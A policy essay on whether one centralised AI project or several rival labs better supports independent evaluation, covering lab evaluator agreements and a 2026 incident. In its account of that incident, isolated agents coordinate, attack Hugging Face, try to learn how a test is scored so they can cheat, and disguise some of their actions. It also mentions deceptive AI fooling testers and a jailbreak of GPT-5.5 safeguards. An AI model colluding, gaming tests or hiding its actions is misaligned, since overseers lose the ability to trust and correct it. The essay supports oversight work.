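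Internal rivals can catch each other's errors more easily than their sponsor's. Forethought gives an extreme example, in which a project's leaders secretly train its AI to be loyal to themselves. If several companies were developing AI, more people outside the conspiracy would have the skill to detect this and a reason to expose it. In a single project, the leaders could decide which models a rival team examined and who heard about its findings.

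*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues more broadly that one organisation typically spends less on looking for weaknesses in its AI than a whole industry does, and is therefore easier for a deceptive AI to fool. The paper gives no figures, and a sponsor could decide to spend more. Its stronger point is that the public often finds faults after a model's release, despite extensive testing beforehand. A secret project would lose those extra testers, and a second team of a few hundred people could not replace them.

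### When separate labs are worse

Competition gives labs a reason to hurry and can also delay warnings. Anthropic found evidence of a fault in Irregular's tests on 23 July, but Irregular did not contact OpenAI about OpenAI's models until 29 July. During those six days, other labs could have kept using the same faulty environment. The director of a single project could have stopped every such test on the first day.

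Information also moved slowly between the British government and the labs. The UK AI Security Institute began its tests on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It detected the unauthorised activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. The institute may have needed the time to work out what had happened, but colleagues in one organisation could have shared their suspicions at once.

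Companies have commercial and legal reasons to withhold details even when they publish. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything about the attack when it released its findings on 26 August. A single project could give its second team every test record, all of its code and unlimited interviews with staff, which is far more access than any AI company has ever given a competitor.

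This argument is strongest for errors that the project's leaders want to find. The director's power to stop everything helps only if the director uses it, and a decision to carry on would also apply everywhere. A merged project would probably also use fewer test environments, to save money and protect its secrets. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was running its own tests with its own monitoring, so it did not depend on Irregular. If a single project had run all its tests in one environment, the same misconfiguration could have affected all of them.

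A project could keep the speed of central control and reduce this danger by requiring its teams to use different contractors. It could also let either team stop tests in a shared system. Neither rule requires separate companies, but someone would have to enforce them when they became expensive.

### Outsiders inside the labs

Outside evaluators are a middle option between internal rivals and separate labs. They could examine several labs, or a single project, without building their own models or answering to the people they examine.

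Such evaluators have found faults that developers missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI, a US government testing body, found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't use them, but then combined them with another kind of attack and succeeded about half the time. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test the final version. That left the institute relying on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

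Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

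OpenAI did not pay for the work, and it shared more than a thousand complete records of what the agents had done. But the investigators focused on a single week. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

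The records were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. A second team with full access would have the same problem, so it would need evidence that the agents could not alter.

There was also far too much material for three people to read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." OpenAI had raised its usage limits to speed up this analysis, so some of those agents probably ran on OpenAI's own models, the kind of system the three were investigating.

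### What happened to the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Anthropic's decision had put public pressure on OpenAI, which could not have happened in the same way if one director had run both labs. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed a White House document agreeing to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The commitment was voluntary (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

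The arrangement with METR that Anthropic announced in October came fairly close to the original promise. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR staff would have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic's employees could tell them almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of the models' design. Anthropic could not stop METR from publishing its conclusions, but could ask it to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance.

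Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, welcomed the access but doubted that METR had enough people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture as another embedded evaluator was more questionable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against this kind of commercial tie in an open letter. An evaluator that hopes to sell more services with the company it is judging has some of the same conflict of interest as an internal team.

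OpenAI's program began badly when, in October, the company dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the dismissals, such fear would hinder evaluators, who depend on employees to tell them where to look.

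On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms in detail:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and limits on publishing what employees say |
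| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers know that something is missing. OpenAI also promised not to remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

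These terms still give evaluators much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. thezvi thinks the projects are worthwhile, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

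Some of the missing standards are being developed. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a framework with four levels of assurance from AVERI, an auditing institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage. It also reports work at Google DeepMind on tests whose questions the developer cannot see, which would stop a lab from training its model to pass them. A centralised project could use the same method to hide one team's tests from the other.

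### Could evaluators replace rival labs?

Evaluators restore some of the independence that a merger would remove, since they have their own leaders and can hire people the labs dismiss. But most do not build advanced models, so they are closer to JASON's outside scientists than to a second weapons laboratory. They can find faults in a lab's evidence but may struggle to tell whether its engineers could have chosen a safer method. They also know far less about a lab's systems than the lab does. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full inquiry into why an agent misbehaved could take weeks or months.

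The labs are also starting to share evaluators, much as they shared Irregular. METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, is investigating Anthropic's accidents, and is working inside both companies. A gap in its methods could cause it to miss the same kind of misbehaviour at both.

A centralised project would make evaluators more important but easier to exclude. When OpenAI offered narrower terms than Anthropic in 2026, critics could point to Anthropic's terms as a working alternative. If only one project existed, its evaluators could not point to a competitor that allowed more, and an evaluator that lost access would have no other advanced models to study. The law or treaty that created the project would therefore have to guarantee evaluators' access, funding and right to publish, in terms the project's director could not change.
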